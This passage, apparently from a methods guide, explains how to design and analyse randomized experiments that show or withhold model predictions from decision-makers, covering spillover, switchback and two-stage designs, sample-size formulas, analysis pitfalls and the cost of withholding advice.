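| Alert fatigue | +(1 − p)(2μ − 1)(1 − μ)β | +1.2 points |
| Calibrated reliance | −(1 − p)β | −10 points |

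All three biases are proportional to the hidden share, so hiding one recommendation in ten instead of one in two would reduce them to a fifth. The experimenter would then need nearly three times as many cases for the same precision. The formulas assume that experience with the model does not affect decisions made without it. It did affect the nurses' decisions, which would add another error.

A design that removes the bias can still give a less accurate estimate if it has more random error. In simulations of automation bias, the double wedge needed about 175 decision-makers to be more accurate than randomizing single decisions when β was 0.2, 833 when it was 0.1 and 3,678 when it was 0.05. In simulations of alert fatigue, it needed more than 5,800 even at the strongest level tested.

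Few experiments are that large. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026, and the median trial had 89 decision-makers who each made 28 decisions. Of these trials, 189 randomized decision-makers, 52 randomized single decisions and 11 randomized groups of decision-makers. Only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lingered after the advice stopped, although every trial gave advice to somebody more than once. An AI tool searched for papers, screened them and extracted their data, which one of the researchers then checked. The check changed the recorded unit of randomization in 64 cases but could not recover papers that the tool had wrongly excluded.

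### How a trial's design changes people's trust in predictions

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, consider judges who see a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant. They argue that a judge's readiness to follow the score depends partly on how many scores the experimenter chooses to show, where they set the threshold for "high risk", and how accurate a model they use.

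Suppose that following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 20 points, and that a judge who has seen no scores follows half of the recommendations they disagree with. Judges may trust the scores more as they see more of them, so that this rate rises from 50% towards 90% as the share of cases with a visible score goes from none to all. If a trial shows every judge half the scores, they follow 70% of these recommendations, and the measured effect is 0.7 × 20 = 14 points. If the trial instead shows one judge all the scores and another judge none, the first judge follows 90% and the measured effect is 18 points. In general, the two estimates differ by aρ/2, where a is the increase in the rate between seeing no scores and seeing all of them (here 0.4) and ρ is the effect of following every recommendation (here 0.2).

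Judges may instead be able to act on only so many warnings. Suppose half the scores recommend detention, and the share of warnings a judge follows falls by 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of the judge's cases that carry a visible warning. A judge who sees half the scores gets a warning in 25% of cases and follows 40% of the warnings, which gives an effect of 8 points. A judge who sees all the scores follows 30%, which gives an effect of 6 points. Randomizing single cases overstates the effect in this case. Because the error can go in either direction, an experimenter who does not know how judges react cannot correct for it afterwards.

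A standard test for spillover may miss it. In a Wisconsin trial with a single judge, researchers found no significant sign that one case affected the next. They compared the actual order of shown and hidden scores with random reorderings. But if the judge reacts to the overall share of visible scores, the test cannot detect that effect, because the share is the same in every order. Wang and Baiocchi add that the trial's researchers acknowledged the test might have lacked the power to find spillover.

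Raji and Liu also used data from that trial to simulate what several judges would have done under each model. Changing the shares of scores the judges saw altered the measured effect by up to ten times for non-white female defendants, but hardly at all for white men. Because the researchers assumed how the judges would react, the simulation shows how large the error could be, but not whether real judges behave this way.

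### The units compared

Randomizing single cases gives the most precise results when cases do not affect one another. Each decision-maker has cases in both arms, so a lenient loan officer or a gifted doctor does not skew the comparison. Randomizing this way is reasonable when decision-makers see few predictions, or when they neither learn how their cases turned out nor discuss them.

If people come back, it is better to randomize by person than by case. A borrower who saw a forecast in spring will remember it when applying again in autumn. A hospital can store the patient's assigned arm in their record, so that every doctor's screen shows or withholds the forecast accordingly. Randomizing by person reduces precision only slightly unless some people return very often.

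Households are a good unit when relatives share advice, as in the child protection trial described in a later section. The loss of precision is again small, because most households contain only a few cases. Experimenters can also measure spillover within households. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) analyses a trial of mailings about school attendance that first selected households and then, in those with several eligible pupils, chose one at random as the subject of the letters. Comparing that pupil's siblings with pupils in households that received no letters shows whether the letters also affected the siblings.

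Randomizing decision-makers, such as doctors, instead of patients prevents a doctor from applying what they learn from one patient's score to patients whose scores are withheld, but it leaves far fewer units to randomize. If 50 doctors see 200 patients each, the trial has 10,000 patients but only 50 units, and if the better doctors happen to land in one arm, adding patients per doctor will not correct the imbalance. Doctors also discuss the model with colleagues and compete for the same intensive-care beds. Where that matters, the experimenter has to randomize whole wards or hospitals, which leaves even fewer units.

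Randomizing by region suits predictions that affect people through shared conditions, such as traffic, house prices or the number of vacant jobs. If every driver in a city sees the forecast, researchers can measure how general use would affect traffic there. But there may be only a dozen comparable cities, each with its own trends, and people cross the borders between regions.

The last option is to randomize time periods, turning the predictions on and off for everyone at once. Such *switchback* experiments are common on digital platforms whose users affect one another, as *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains. Their weakness is that effects carry over from one period to the next.

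Suppose an app's forecasts cut the average journey from 40 minutes to 30 once drivers are used to them, but the average is 35 on the first day after forecasts are switched on or off. If the app tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to show forecasts, half of all days come right after a switch. Journeys then average 32.5 minutes on days with forecasts and 37.5 on days without, so the measured saving is five minutes instead of ten. Tossing the coin once a week would raise the estimate to 9.3 minutes, but would give only 52 random assignments a year.

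Discarding the first day after each change removes the error in this example. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) studies this remedy, called a burn-in period, for carryover that fades gradually. Without burn-in, the error shrinks no faster than in proportion to the inverse cube root of the experiment's length, so halving it requires an experiment at least eight times as long, whereas an ordinary experiment needs four times as many cases. Burn-in considerably improved the estimates in the paper's simulations.

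Periods are also seldom independent. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, note that these experiments often have few randomized blocks of time, and that outcomes vary with the season and depend on the days before. They offer a significance test that remains valid with few blocks. An experiment can also get more draws by combining place and time, as in *Clustered Switchback Designs for Experimentation Under Spatio-temporal Interference* (2023). Ten cities and 20 fortnights give 200 combinations, and the app can randomize each one separately.

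### Varying the share of people who see a forecast

Randomizing whole hospitals avoids spillover between patients but does not measure it. A *two-stage* design does both. The experimenter first assigns each hospital at random to a share, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, and then shows forecasts to that share of its patients' nurses, again at random. In the example from the beginning of this section, the results would be:

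| Share of forecasts shown | Falls, forecast shown | Falls, forecast hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30% |
| 50% | 18% | 24% |
| 100% | 18% | – |

In hospitals that show half the forecasts, the fall rates of patients with shown and hidden forecasts differ by six points. The spillover is the difference between patients with hidden forecasts in these hospitals and patients in hospitals that show none, whose fall rate is six points higher. Comparing hospitals that show every forecast with hospitals that show none gives the full effect of 12 points.

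The design is ordinary randomization of cases if every hospital has the same share, and randomization of hospitals if the only shares are 0% and 100%. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi, 2022) treats both as special cases of one family of designs.

The analysis has to limit who can affect whom. As *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) points out, a case might otherwise have a different outcome for every possible assignment of all the cases. With only 20 patients, there are more than a million possible assignments. Researchers usually assume that spillover stays within a hospital, and often that it depends only on the share of forecasts shown, regardless of which patients they belong to.

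An experiment at an American university shows how much a comparison within groups can miss. Duflo and Saez (2002), in *The Role of Information and Social Interactions in Retirement Plan Decisions*, randomly chose some departments and offered some of their employees a reward for attending an information fair about the university's benefits. In the published version, Duflo and Saez report that, compared with departments where nobody was offered the reward, attendance was more than five times as high among employees who were offered it and three times as high among their colleagues who were not.

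Five and eleven months later, more people had joined the retirement plan in the chosen departments than in the others. The increase was almost as large for colleagues who were not offered the reward as for those who were, so a comparison within departments would have found almost no effect. Colleagues may have talked to each other, but Duflo and Saez also consider that the reward may have attracted people who had less to gain from the fair, or weakened their motivation to act on what they heard. The experiment offered information and money rather than forecasts, but colleagues could pass on an encouraging forecast in the same way.

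Each additional share leaves fewer hospitals assigned to each one. *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2018) shows that designs better able to identify spillover have less power to detect the average effect. An experimenter with 20 hospitals who only has to decide whether to adopt the model should therefore use just 0% and 100%. Intermediate shares are worth including if the hospital might show forecasts for only some patients, or if the experimenter wants to know how far off earlier trials of single cases were.

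In such a design, a single decision-maker can take the place of the hospital. Assigning some judges to see no scores, some to see half of them and some to see all of them would test whether exposure changes their trust in the scores, as Raji and Liu suggest. They report that researchers have rarely used two-stage designs to study how people work with algorithms.

### When a pilot group reacts differently from everyone else

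Organisations often show a new model's predictions to a small group first. Suppose 2% of a city's drivers test a navigation app that sends them down a side street and forecasts a journey of 20 minutes. The street is empty, so the forecast comes true. Once every driver has the app, the same advice fills the street and the journey takes 35 minutes. Choosing the 2% at random would not reveal this delay, because the pilot would still put too few drivers on the street to congest it.

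Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how wrong a model can be about a population when the sample it learned from has reacted to its predictions. They make few assumptions about the form of the reaction, and prove limits on the error that hold even in the worst case, where the sample fulfils the predictions while the population negates them. They give the example of an app whose test users in San Francisco trust it and behave as it forecasts, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite. Retraining on the test users' data would then make the model perform worse even though it appeared to improve.

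Rodemann and colleagues calculated one such limit with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had changes in their recorded characteristics within 14 days. They treated these changes as reactions to a model that assigns job training. They could guarantee with 95% confidence that a model refitted to the changed data would have an error among all job seekers at most 0.30 higher than its error in the sample. This guarantee is weak, because the error is measured as logarithmic loss, and always forecasting 50% gives a loss of 0.69.

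Only 0.01 of the 0.30 came from the limited size of the sample. The other 0.29 came from the 3% of people whose records had changed, so a larger sample with the same rate of change would hardly help. The limit on the error approaches zero only if the share of people who react does too. In a partly simulated version, the researchers assigned between 1% and 50% of job seekers to training and assumed that everyone trained found work. The limit grew as training reached more people, which the researchers call a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it.

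They advise keeping the model fitted before anyone reacted and using the later data to estimate how many people will react. That estimate assumes the original sample was drawn at random from the population, but San Francisco's drivers are not a random sample. It also shows only how many people react, not in which direction. To learn the direction when the app is in general use, the company could launch it fully in randomly chosen cities and compare them with the others.

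### Forecasts published to everyone

An experimenter can't withhold a forecast on the evening news from selected people, since anyone can see it. The experimenter can still randomize which events get a published forecast, or when or where it appears.

Randomizing events works if there are many similar events. A polling institute could prepare forecasts for several hundred local elections, seal them all, and then publish a random half. The unpublished half would serve as silent predictions. The institute could then measure both the accuracy gap and the issuing effect, provided no rival publishes forecasts for the same elections.

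Financial researchers have already randomized publicity in this way. In *Earnings announcement promotions*, Lawrence, Ryans and colleagues (2018) chose a random sample of firms that were announcing earnings and promoted news articles about them to 1% of Yahoo Finance users. The promoted firms' shares had higher abnormal returns (returns beyond what would normally be expected) that day. The result was stronger on days with fewer promoted firms, which suggests that the firms competed for attention and that spillover between events can occur even when they are randomized.

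Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, came closer to an experiment on public forecasts. Traders in a prediction market bet on an event, and the price serves as a forecast of its probability. The researchers randomly moved prices in 817 markets by placing trades, and could still detect the effect 60 days later, although it had partly faded. They measured the effect on prices but not on whether the events happened. Even with outcomes for all 817 events, comparing two equal groups would give a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for events with even odds, which is too large to detect a small influence.

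Researchers can randomize the time of publication when the order does not matter to the publisher. In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded 2 to 5 news outlets at a time to write articles on an agreed subject. A coin toss then decided which of two consecutive weeks the outlets would publish them in. The articles could reach millions of people, but the researchers counted each experiment as a single observation because those people could talk to one another.

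King and colleagues chose pairs of weeks when they expected no relevant news, and relied on the coin flip to balance any unexpected news. Trial runs had suggested that an article's influence lasted about three days, so a week between the two possible dates was enough to prevent most carryover. They found that the articles increased social media posts in the broad policy area by about 63% of a normal day's volume, or some 13,000 posts over the week. This estimate applies only to quiet weeks, because they avoided weeks when they expected relevant news.

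A forecaster can copy this design if each week has its own outcome. A health agency that forecasts weekly flu admissions could publish in randomly chosen weeks, then compare admissions and forecast accuracy between the weeks with and without a published forecast. For an election, the institute could compare donations or new voter registrations in the two weeks. It could not compare the election result, because the vote comes after both weeks and the forecast will have appeared by then either way.

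Randomizing by place means publishing the forecast only in the newspapers or on the websites of randomly chosen regions. This suits local outcomes such as water use or hospital visits. National media and social networks may spread the forecast to the other regions, which would make the two groups more alike and the measured effect too small.

### A single national event

None of these options can measure how much a forecast changed the result of a particular national election, because the election happens only once, either with the forecast or without it.

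A forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) says Labour unexpectedly lost the British election of 1970 because the polls led its supporters to expect a landslide and see no point in voting. This is plausible, but nobody observed the same election without polls. Conservative voters might have stayed at home too, or the polls might have been wrong about how people intended to vote.

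Detailed records of public opinion do not show whether a forecast changed people's behaviour, because the news that changes forecasts can also change behaviour. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) discusses a prediction market whose price for an outcome jumped from 19% to 50% in about 24 hours. Anyone who then changed their behaviour may have been reacting to the price or to whatever had moved it. According to the paper, separating the two would require an event that shifted the price for unrelated reasons, or statistical methods that do not yet exist for these markets.

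Experimenters can still show a forecast to randomly chosen voters and ask whether they intend to vote, as in some of the election experiments covered in a later section. This measures how individuals react to being shown the forecast when many people in the withheld arm have heard it elsewhere. It leaves out the reactions of donors who give up on a candidate, campaigns that move their staff and journalists who change their coverage, all of whom respond to the public forecast before voters hear from them. An experiment across hundreds of local elections could include those reactions, but it would measure an average effect across those elections, and the effect of the polls in 1970 could have been quite different.

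## Calculating sample size and analysing the results

After choosing the unit of randomization, the experimenter has to decide how many cases to include. An experiment that is too small will often miss a real effect, and the organisation may wrongly conclude that its predictions have no influence. One that is too large withholds useful predictions from more people than necessary.

### Cases needed in each arm

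The number depends on the smallest effect worth detecting and on the experiment's *power*, the probability that it will detect an effect of that size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at a significance level of 5%, which means that if there is no effect, they will wrongly report one 5% of the time. To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, each arm then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

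cases. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance puts an estimate more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time. If the true difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, the estimate will therefore be significant 80% of the time.

Suppose 40% of students complete a course without seeing a prediction, and the college wants to detect a rise to 50%. It needs 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 students per arm. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly different formula that uses the average of the two rates in one term, which gives 388. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the college needs about 515 students per arm.

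Gower-Winter and Krempl, whose test compares randomly assigned "yes" and "no" predictions, give a formula that produces a much smaller number:

N = 3.84 × [2(p₁ + p₂) − (p₁ + p₂)²] / [2(p₁ − p₂)²]

One way to choose the sample size is to calculate the chi-squared statistic for a table in which every count is exactly as expected, then find the N that makes it equal to 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. To detect a difference between 40% and 50%, this method gives about 190 cases per group. But real counts vary around their expected values, so about half the time the observed difference will be smaller than expected and the test will miss the effect. The power formula in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* also gives a power of 50% for 190 cases per group. The method uses 1.96 squared, which is 3.84, and leaves out the 0.84 that a power formula adds to 1.96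 before squaring for 80% power. An experimenter who wants 80% power should double the sample size this method gives.

Even 385 students per arm give only a rough estimate of the size of the effect. If the college finds the ten-point difference it expected, the 95% confidence interval will run from 3 to 17 points. Narrowing it to three points on either side would take about 2,090 students per arm. An experimenter who hopes to show that predictions have little influence needs a narrow interval like this, because a wide interval around zero would not rule out a large effect.

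### What raises the number

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the sample. This makes rare outcomes expensive to study, because even a large proportional change in a rare event amounts to only a few cases per thousand. If showing a forecast prevents one bad outcome in five, the experimenter needs:

| Rate, forecast withheld | Rate, forecast shown | Cases per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 385 |
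| 10% | 8% | 3,210 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |

The difference of six clicks per 10,000 in the online fashion shop would take roughly 220,000 recommendations per arm to detect with 80% power.

A small withheld arm also increases the total sample needed. *Power calculations*, a guide by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, shows that the required total is proportional to 1/(P(1 − P)), where P is the share of cases in one arm. This factor is 4 for equal arms and 11.1 if the experimenter withholds only 10% of predictions. The college would then need about 2,100 students instead of 770, although only 210 of them would go without a prediction instead of 385. Which design is better depends on how much harm withholding advice does, which the next section discusses.

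Clustering matters when the draw assigns whole groups, such as all of a doctor's patients. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient of another doctor would. The *intracluster correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. With m cases in each group, the experimenter has to multiply the sample size by the *design effect*,

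1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.02 in the previous section's trial of 50 doctors with 200 patients each, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98, so the 10,000 patients provide as much information as about 2,000 independent ones. Adding patients without adding doctors could never raise this figure above 50/0.02 = 2,500.

Experimenters can often estimate ρ from existing records. In *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials*, Jawad, Prevost and Gale (2026) used data on 417,675 babies in English and Welsh neonatal units to estimate correlations of 0.0054 for survival and 0.045 for length of stay. With 40 babies per unit, the design effects would be 1.2 and 2.8. Outcomes that reflect how a unit delivers care were generally more clustered than survival, so an experimenter who measures the effect of predictions on staff decisions should not use a correlation estimated for survival.

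Small groups can also have a noticeable design effect if their members are very alike. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in which child protection workers could see an algorithm's risk scores for some randomly chosen households but not others. The power calculation assumed an average of two children per household and a correlation of 0.4 within households. If every household had two children, the design effect would be 1.4.

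Late outcomes reduce power if the analyst counts them as events that did not happen. Suppose the college closes its experiment when only half the eventual completions have been recorded. The rates of 40% and 50% then look like 20% and 25%, and detecting the difference takes about 1,090 students per arm. The college should follow every student for the same length of time. Analysing only the students whose results are known would over-represent dropouts, because a student who drops out in the second week has a known result long before one who finishes. In Grimon and Mills's trial, children referred near the end had little time to appear in hospital records. The estimated reduction in an index of harm was 0.050 standard deviations for all children and 0.062 for those referred in the first year.

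Unread predictions also shrink the measured effect. Child protection workers wrote down the score in 73% of the cases where they could see it. If 73% of shown predictions are read and the others have no influence, the difference between the arms falls to 73% of its full size. The sample must then grow by a factor of 1/0.73², or about 1.9, so the college would need about 720 students per arm instead of 385. If people read only one prediction in ten, the sample must be 100 times as large.

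David McKenzie explains in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* that this rule can be too pessimistic. For example, if loan officers open the forecast mainly for borderline applicants, where it is most likely to change their decision, the unread forecasts would have had little influence, and the experiment loses less power than the rule predicts. The rule is too optimistic if the people whose decisions the forecast would change most are the least likely to read it.

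These factors multiply. If the college expects students to read 73% of predictions, the design effect is 1.4 and the college loses track of 10% of students, it needs 385 × (1 / 0.73²) × 1.4 / 0.9, or about 1,120 students per arm.

Adjusting for the silent predictions can recover some of the lost precision, because a good forecast explains some of the otherwise random variation in outcomes. In the earlier example of 10,000 students, adjusting for the adviser's predictions would reduce the required sample by about 20%.

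### Checking the split and the balance

The analysis begins by checking the number of cases in each arm. If the college withholds 10% of 10,000 predictions at random, the withheld arm should contain about 1,000 students, with a standard deviation of 30. Finding only 900 would be a strong sign that something went wrong, because a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

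Such a gap could arise if the software logs students in the shown arm when it displays the prediction, but logs students in the withheld arm only at their next visit. Students who give up immediately would be missing from the withheld arm but not from the shown arm. If 500 of the 1,000 students assigned to the withheld arm completed the course and the 100 missing students did not, that arm's completion rate would appear to be 56% instead of 50%. The college might conclude that its predictions discourage students, even though they had no effect on completion.

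Online companies call this a sample ratio mismatch. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists faulty assignment and lost data among its causes, and warns that the resulting selection bias invalidates any conclusion from the experiment. The experimenter should therefore find the cause before looking at outcomes. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022), which describes eBay's system, recommends checking as early as possible so that the experimenter loses less time to a fault. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) offers a test that an experimenter can repeat after every new case without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm.

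The next check is whether the arms are alike in everything recorded before randomization. Comparing the silent predictions is especially useful, since each one summarizes many features that matter for the outcome. Some features will differ by chance, so testing them all together is better than testing them one at a time. Grimon and Mills tested whether children's characteristics predicted which arm they were in and found no sign that they did (p = 0.74).

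Grimon and Mills knew of one fault in their draw. For a small part of the sample, a coding error made a child's chance of being in each arm depend on the number of siblings. They corrected for this by comparing children from sibling groups of the same size. This correction works only if the analyst knows exactly how the draw went wrong.

### The intention-to-treat effect

The main estimate is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in outcome between the arms as assigned, whether or not anyone read the predictions. If 50% of students complete the course in the shown arm and 40% in the withheld arm, the effect is ten percentage points.

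Removing the unread predictions from the shown arm would undo the randomization. If loan officers look at predictions mainly when an applicant already worries them, the shown arm would be left with riskier applicants than the withheld arm, and the forecasts would seem to cause defaults.

The intention-to-treat effect is also the one an organisation needs to know if it plans to offer predictions without requiring their use. Grimon and Mills treat it as the relevant effect for policy because child protection workers were free to ignore the score.

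The margin of error has to reflect the unit of randomization. If the study randomized doctors, an analysis that treats each patient as independent will give a margin of error that is too small. In the example with 50 doctors, the correct margin is about 2.2 times as large (√4.98). Statistical software can make this correction if the analyst specifies the groups, although the usual method is unreliable when there are only a few groups.

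### How the effect varies with the prediction

The analyst then checks whether high and low predictions have different effects. A regression can do this by relating the outcome Y to the arm Z, the recorded prediction P and their product:

Y = a + bZ + cP + dZP + error

The effect of showing a prediction of P is b + dP. The *interaction*, d, measures how much that effect changes as the prediction rises from 0 to 1. In the example of 10,000 students, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the regression gives

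Y = 0.4 − 0.2Z + 0.2P + 0.4ZP.

Showing a "no" therefore lowers the completion rate by 20 points, and showing a "yes" raises it by 20. If the analyst subtracts the average prediction, 0.5, from P before running the regression, b becomes the average effect, which is zero.

A positive interaction means that outcomes follow the predictions more closely when people see them. The interaction is negative when warnings lead nurses to protect high-risk patients, because the difference in outcomes between high-risk and low-risk patients shrinks. In the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for trials, Grimon and Mills committed to comparing outcomes both between arms and at given risk scores. Such a commitment matters because an analyst who tests for interactions with 20 features will probably find a significant one by chance.

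Interactions are harder to detect than average effects. If the arms are the same size and half the predictions are "yes" and half "no", the estimated interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many cases.

### Calibration by arm

The regression assumes that the effect changes at a constant rate as the prediction rises, which may be false for probability forecasts. For example, borrowers with forecasts near the bank's cut-off might react strongly while all others ignore theirs. To find such patterns, the analyst groups the forecasts into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares the two arms' outcome rates within each band.

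Narrow bands can leave too few withheld cases for a precise comparison. If 10,000 forecasts fall evenly into ten bands and the experimenter withholds 10%, each band has only 100 withheld cases. Where the outcome rate is near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the arms is then about ten percentage points either way. With three bands, it is about six points. The analyst should choose the bands before seeing the outcomes, because an analyst who has seen them can easily find boundaries that make a chance difference look important.

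### The accuracy gap and its interval

For yes-or-no predictions, accuracy is a proportion, so the standard error of the accuracy gap is

√[A₁(1 − A₁)/n₁ + A₀(1 − A₀)/n₀],

where A₁ and A₀ are the accuracies in the shown and withheld arms, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of cases. Suppose the college withholds 10% of its 10,000 predictions, and the adviser is again right 80% of the time in the shown arm and 60% in the withheld arm. The standard error is √(0.16/9,000 + 0.24/1,000) = 0.016. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about three points, so the gap is 20 points, with an interval from 17 to 23.

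The 1,000 withheld cases account for 93% of the variance, so adding students to the shown arm would hardly narrow the interval. Splitting the same 10,000 students equally between the two arms would reduce the margin to 1.8 points.

For the Brier score, the analyst compares the two arms' averages in the same way, using the observed spread of the scores to calculate the standard error. The AUC is based on comparisons between cases, so it can't be calculated by averaging a score for each case. A common solution is the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the gap between the arms each time. If the experimenter randomized doctors, the computer has to resample doctors, keeping all of each doctor's patients together.

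### The effect among people who read the prediction

An experimenter may also want to know how strongly a prediction influences people who actually read it. If nobody in the withheld arm can read one, the estimate is

effect among readers = intention-to-treat effect / share of shown predictions read.

If the intention-to-treat effect is 7.3 points and people read 73% of the predictions, the effect among readers is 7.3 / 0.73 = 10 points. The accuracy gap scales the same way, so an overall gap of 20 points would be about 27 among readers.

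This calculation assumes that being in the shown arm affects the outcome only if someone reads the prediction. The assumption fails if a student who never opens the message hears the prediction from a tutor, or if a loan officer takes less care because a forecast is available to check later. Grimon and Mills had an unusual chance to test it because the system was temporarily unavailable when workers tried to look up the scores of 11% of the children in the shown arm. These children's outcomes were similar to those of children in the withheld arm, which is consistent with the assumption.

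The estimated effect among readers also depends on measuring readership correctly. Grimon and Mills's intention-to-treat estimate of −0.05 standard deviations becomes about −0.07 when divided by the recorded readership rate of 0.73. But workers may have looked at some scores without writing them down. If they read 90% of the scores, the effect among readers would be about −0.056.

If some people in the withheld arm also manage to read their predictions, the analyst divides the difference in outcomes between the arms by the difference in their reading rates. This also assumes that nobody would read a prediction only when it was supposed to be hidden. The result estimates the effect only for people who read the prediction because of the random draw, not for those who chose not to read it. Dividing enlarges the margin of error along with the estimate, so it cannot make an insignificant result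 significant.

### Signs that the experiment has failed

| Problem | Effect on the results | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld predictions leak | The influence of predictions looks too small | Access logs or case notes reveal that staff knew a hidden prediction |
| The developer updates the model | The results mix two models | The predictions, or their accuracy in the withheld arm, change suddenly |
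| Staff record more outcomes when they see a forecast | Showing forecasts seems to make the event more common | Minor events increase but serious ones do not |
| People drop out | The error can go either way | Drop-out differs between arms, or the remaining cases have different silent predictions |
| The experimenter keeps checking the results | False positives become more common and effects look too large | The experiment ended on an unplanned date, just after the result became significant |
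| Opposite effects cancel out | A real influence looks like none | The average effect is near zero but the interaction is not |

Leaks can happen even when the software works as intended. In the child protection trial, 80 children in the withheld arm had visible scores because their families' composition had changed. Grimon and Mills kept them in their assigned arm and checked that the main result held under different assumptions about them. Leaks increase the required sample because they reduce the difference in reading rates between the arms. If people read 73% of shown predictions and 10% of withheld ones, the required sample grows by a factor of 1/0.63², or 2.5, compared with 1.9 without leaks.

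Staff can also pass on what they have learned without revealing a score. Grimon and Mills looked for this spillover by testing whether children in the withheld arm had different outcomes on days when workers saw scores for more of the other children. They found no sign of it, but their confidence intervals were wide.

A model update does less damage if both arms receive the new version at the same time, because the analyst can then compare the arms within each version. If the software displays predictions from the new version but keeps recording silent predictions from the old one, the accuracy gap between the arms will include the difference in quality between the versions. The analyst can detect this mismatch by checking the version number stored with each prediction.

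Differences in how outcomes are recorded can make a forecast appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose 30% of patients fall in both arms, but nurses report 90% of falls after seeing a warning and 70% otherwise. The recorded rates will be 27% and 21%, and the warnings will seem to cause falls. Grimon and Mills faced a similar problem, because an investigation can lead to a medical examination that uncovers old injuries. They took their outcomes from hospital records instead of the agency's files, and excluded the first 30 days after randomization. The results were similar when they included those days and when they excluded the first 60.

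Enlarging the sample makes up for drop-out only if the people who leave are a random selection. Suppose the college loses track of 10% of students in the shown arm and none in the withheld arm. It can calculate the completion rate in the shown arm once as if all the missing students had finished and once as if none had. The two rates differ by ten percentage points, which is as large as the effect the college hoped to detect. Equal drop-out can still bias the result, since a discouraging forecast may drive weak students out of the shown arm while strong students leave the withheld arm out of boredom.

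Checking repeatedly for significance makes a false positive more likely. If there is no effect, an experimenter who tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, will still report an effect about 14% of the time, or about 19% with ten checks. The experimenter can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or by using a test designed for repeated checks.

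A null result needs at least as much scrutiny as a positive one. Opposite effects may have cancelled out, either between kinds of case or over time, like Wang and Baiocchi's immediate and habituation effects. A change over time may also have a simpler cause, such as shorter follow-up for later cases. Grimon and Mills think this may be the only reason they found similar effects in the first three quarters of their sample and none in the last.

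Experiments that find no effect are often just too small to detect one. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in how many children the agency removed from their homes, but they had only about a 20% chance of detecting a change of 15%. They warn readers not to draw strong conclusions from this result.

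## Weighing the cost of withholding advice

A hospital that hides half its forecasts of falls deliberately keeps useful information from nurses. When a patient whose forecast was hidden falls, the hospital may have recorded an 80% risk days earlier, and a nurse who had seen it might have moved her to a bed near the desk. Researchers testing a new drug can usually justify withholding it from some patients because nobody yet knows whether it works and every patient agreed to take part. An organisation that withholds predictions may have neither justification. It probably built the model expecting it to help, and the patient may never have heard of the experiment.

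### When withholding does more good than harm

An accurate forecast doesn't always help the person it is about. In the radiotherapy example, patients died earlier because doctors followed an accurate model. In a trial of kidney-injury alerts, described in the next section, showing the alerts may have harmed patients at some hospitals. If nobody has tested how a model affects outcomes, patients whose forecasts are withheld may be safer than those whose forecasts are shown.

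Suppose a college expects its advice to raise the completion rate by ten percentage points, but accepts that it might lower the rate by ten instead. Detecting either change takes about 385 students per arm. If the advice helps, withholding it from 385 students means about 38 fewer completions. If it harms and the college gives it untested to the next 10,000 students, there will be 1,000 fewer completions. With an 80% chance of detecting the harm, the experiment saves more completions than it loses, on average, whenever the chance that the advice is harmful exceeds about 4%. But the students who go without advice do not benefit from the results, so a net gain does not settle the objection to withholding it.

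How many predictions the college should hide also depends on how sure it is that the advice helps. The 10% withheld arm from the previous section leaves only 210 students without advice. That number could not fall below about 190 however large the shown arm became, because the college needs that many to measure the completion rate without advice. But the shown arm grows from 385 students under an equal split to 1,890, all of whom are exposed to any harm the advice does. A small withheld arm therefore makes sense when the advice very probably helps, and an equal split is better when it could either help or harm.

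Withholding predictions can also protect later patients from the kind of retraining that went wrong in the radiotherapy example. A hospital can retrain its model on a *holdout set*, a group of patients treated without the model's predictions, instead of on patients whose care the model has influenced. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) gives a deliberately exaggerated example about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent.

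Under ordinary care, 60% of women of a certain kind develop the condition. Once a risk score identifies them, doctors give nearly all of them aspirin and only 2% do. A new score trained on these records puts their risk at 2%. Doctors are reassured and prescribe less aspirin than they did before they had any score, so the risk rises to 70%. With 1,000 such women in each period, and a holdout set of 100 in the second row, the number of cases would be:

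| Policy | Before retraining | After retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
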